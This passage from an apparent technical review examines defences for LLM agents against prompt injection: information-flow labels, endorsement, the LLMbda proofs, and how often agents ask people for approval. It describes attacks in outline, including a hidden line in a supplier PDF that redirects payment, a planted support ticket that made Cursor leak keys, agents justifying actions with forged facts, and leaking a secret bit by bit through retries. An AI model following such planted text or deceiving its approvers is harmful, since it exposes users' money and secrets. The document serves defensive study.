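| Qwen2.5-72B | 46% | 29% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 31% | 46% |

PACT kept more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL on every model. The test is much weaker evidence about protection, because it used only 27 injections and the undefended models already resisted all but one to three of them. The results table shows PACT stopping all 27 on every model, but the paper's text gives 96.3% for Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, which would mean one injection succeeded on each.

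PACT's weak point is again the labels. Given correct roles and sources, it made no mistakes in 17 scenarios that its team had designed. In real use, a program has to infer the roles and sources from each tool's description and the data. On 20 real MCP tools, the program got 87% of the roles and 77% of the sources right. Some arguments are ambiguous. For example, a field called "query" may hold harmless search words in one tool and a database command in another. PACT treats ambiguous fields strictly, which is safer but blocks some legitimate work.

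In PACT's form of endorsement, a trusted procedure can issue a certificate that clears a value for a stated role, up to a maximum level of trust. The value keeps its list of original sources, and the certificate doesn't apply to any other role. For instance, a certificate that clears a number as a price wouldn't clear the same digits as an account number.

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI and a rough imitation of PACT's approach on 20 attacks and six harmless actions. CXI rejected all 20 attacks, while the imitation rejected 12. Both allowed all six harmless actions. The test cases came from CXI's designer, who notes that the imitation isn't PACT itself.

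### What a proof about endorsement covers

Garby and colleagues have proved a general result about endorsement using LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for agents. Every value in LLMbda carries a label, and a program can raise a value's trust only with an explicit `endorse` step, so a reviewer can find every endorsement by searching the program. Garby and colleagues contrast this with Fides, into which Costa and colleagues built an exception for small answers. When that exception is on, a reviewer looking at one run can't tell an intended release from a real leak.

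Their basic theorem covers programs that endorse nothing. The result about endorsement concerns labels with two independent parts, such as integrity and secrecy. Relaxing one part leaves the guarantee for the other intact, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. Suppose a buyer endorses the supplier's PDF, and two runs differ only in the prices in a competitor's secret quote. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, each result the assistant labels public must be equally likely in both runs. Endorsing the PDF therefore can't by itself turn the competitor's prices into public text.

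The guarantee has an exception for runs that don't finish. Let d₁ and d₂ be the chances that the two runs never finish, perhaps because a rule stopped them. For their basic theorem, Garby and colleagues show that the difference Δ between the two sets of public results, on a standard statistical measure, satisfies

Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

If both runs always finish, Δ is zero and an outsider learns nothing. If one fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, Δ is at most 0.03. Each such leak is small, but repeated leaks can add up. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tracked labels inside an ordinary retry loop but did not track the loop itself. An attacker could learn one more bit from each blocked attempt and eventually read out a whole secret.

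The team checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and the same code runs the agent. This makes a mistake in the proofs unlikely, but the result still assumes that someone has labeled the inputs correctly, and the tracking covers only what happens inside LLMbda. The theorem also doesn't establish whether an endorsement was wise.

The effect of endorsement also depends on the rules that use the labels. In the version of Fides that Kolluri and colleagues tested, an email may go out if either every recipient may read the data or a trusted context led to the decision. Once someone endorses the whole PDF, the context stays trusted. An email prompted by the hidden line could then meet the second condition and disclose the other quotes, although nobody had changed a secrecy label. A company that doesn't want endorsement to affect secrecy needs a rule that checks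 the recipients every time.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda and attacked it 1,296 times on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Two attacks succeeded, presumably because the labels and rules allowed them, if the proof is right. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

### Asking a person less often

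When no code can check a value, the application can ask a person to approve a single action or to endorse a piece of text. Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the difference with an email listing ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten without asking again.

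Their agent, Prudentia, accounts for this difference when it plans. When it justifies opening a hidden variable, it must also list the actions it expects to take afterwards. It can ask for endorsement if several consequential actions will follow, or open the variable without asking if none will, since an untrusted context does no harm when the agent only has to answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites this work as a way to reduce approval requests without losing usefulness.

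With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked for approval before every consequential action made about 48 requests across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels, so that it asked only when an action broke a rule, cut this to 32 with no loss of completed tasks. Fides needed 19 and Prudentia about 17. The gap between Fides and Prudentia was wider with o4-mini. On data-dependent tasks, where the choice between endorsement and approval matters most, Prudentia cut requests by a factor of up to 2.5.

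The study by Kolluri and colleagues involved no real users. They counted requests in runs without attacks and assumed a person would approve them. In runs with attacks, they assumed a person would stop every harmful action. Their figures therefore measure how often an agent interrupts someone, but don't measure how well that person decides.

The count also treats all questions as equal. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list, a payment to an unknown account. With separate approvals, the user sees a payment request that shows the account, whereas with endorsement the payment is one more line in a long email, and a single mistaken click authorises everything in the list. Asking once is safer only if the user reads the email more carefully than they would have read eleven separate requests.

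### What the person sees

People who see many harmless approval requests tend to stop reading them. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on this *confirmation fatigue*. In their own browsing tests, an ordinary agent needed about three approvals for each simple task on a copy of GitLab.

Tired users can also turn off approval requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the code editor Cursor, in which a planted support ticket led the agent to leak secret keys. The attack worked only if the developer had disabled approval for the ticketing tool or turned on a mode that runs actions automatically, so mandatory approval might have stopped it.

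Fixed rules can decide when to ask, so that planted text can't suppress the question. They don't ensure that the question is honest. In the agent data injection attacks, coding agents did ask for approval, but they justified the action with forged facts. A person who checks such a request against its own explanation will find that everything fits. If the purchasing assistant's model writes the request, it might read:

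> Pay the supplier's new account, which finance has approved?

The monitor could instead write the request from its own records:

> Pay $6,000 to the account ending in 4417? This account number comes only from the supplier's PDF. The finance record for this supplier lists an account ending in 9052.

The second version gives the person a fact that the attacker didn't write. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing labels and sources this way, since attackers can't change them, but leave designing and testing such screens to later work. As when reviewing uploads, the person also has to see the extracted text, including any hidden line.

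Even a well-designed consent request can ask users for a decision that nobody could make from what is on the screen. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an attack in which a web page gets an agent to copy a command and paste it into the computer's terminal. Asking the user to consent to each paste would help, but the user would then have to tell proper instructions from data, which the model has just failed to do.

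### Choosing who answers

The right person to endorse a fact can check it without relying on the document that contains it, and has authority over what depends on it. That person will differ from one part of the order to another. The employee who wants the chairs is the easiest person to ask, but can't tell whether the supplier has changed banks. Someone in finance can check by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

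| Part of the order | Source | What gives it authority | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email address | Approved-supplier list | The department that keeps the list | The list is out of date |
| Price | PDF | Code that accepts only a number within the spending limit | The supplier overcharges within the limit |
| Delivery address | PDF | Code that accepts only the company's own offices | The chairs go to the wrong office |
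| Change of bank account | PDF | A finance officer who phones the supplier | The officer skips the call |
| Description of the chairs | PDF | Nothing, since the email only quotes it | A later reader or agent acts on it |
| Placing the order | Employee's request | A permit for one order | The employee asked for the wrong thing |

Code makes some of these decisions, but it applies a decision that a person made in advance by writing the code or the rule it enforces. A mistake in that earlier decision will affect every order until someone notices, while a mistaken approval of one payment affects only that payment. This is a reason to let code endorse values that could do little harm, such as a choice among four offices, and to have people approve the few that could empty an account.

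The price doesn't quite fit the pattern, because the company has no independent record of what the supplier charges. It doesn't need one, because the supplier has the authority to set its own price, and a quote is an offer the company can accept or refuse. The company only has to establish that the quote came from the supplier, which a login or a signature can do, and that it is willing to pay. The supplier is also the authority on its own bank account, but an intruder in the supplier's systems gains little by changing a price and a great deal by changing an account number, so the account number is the one field worth confirming by phone.
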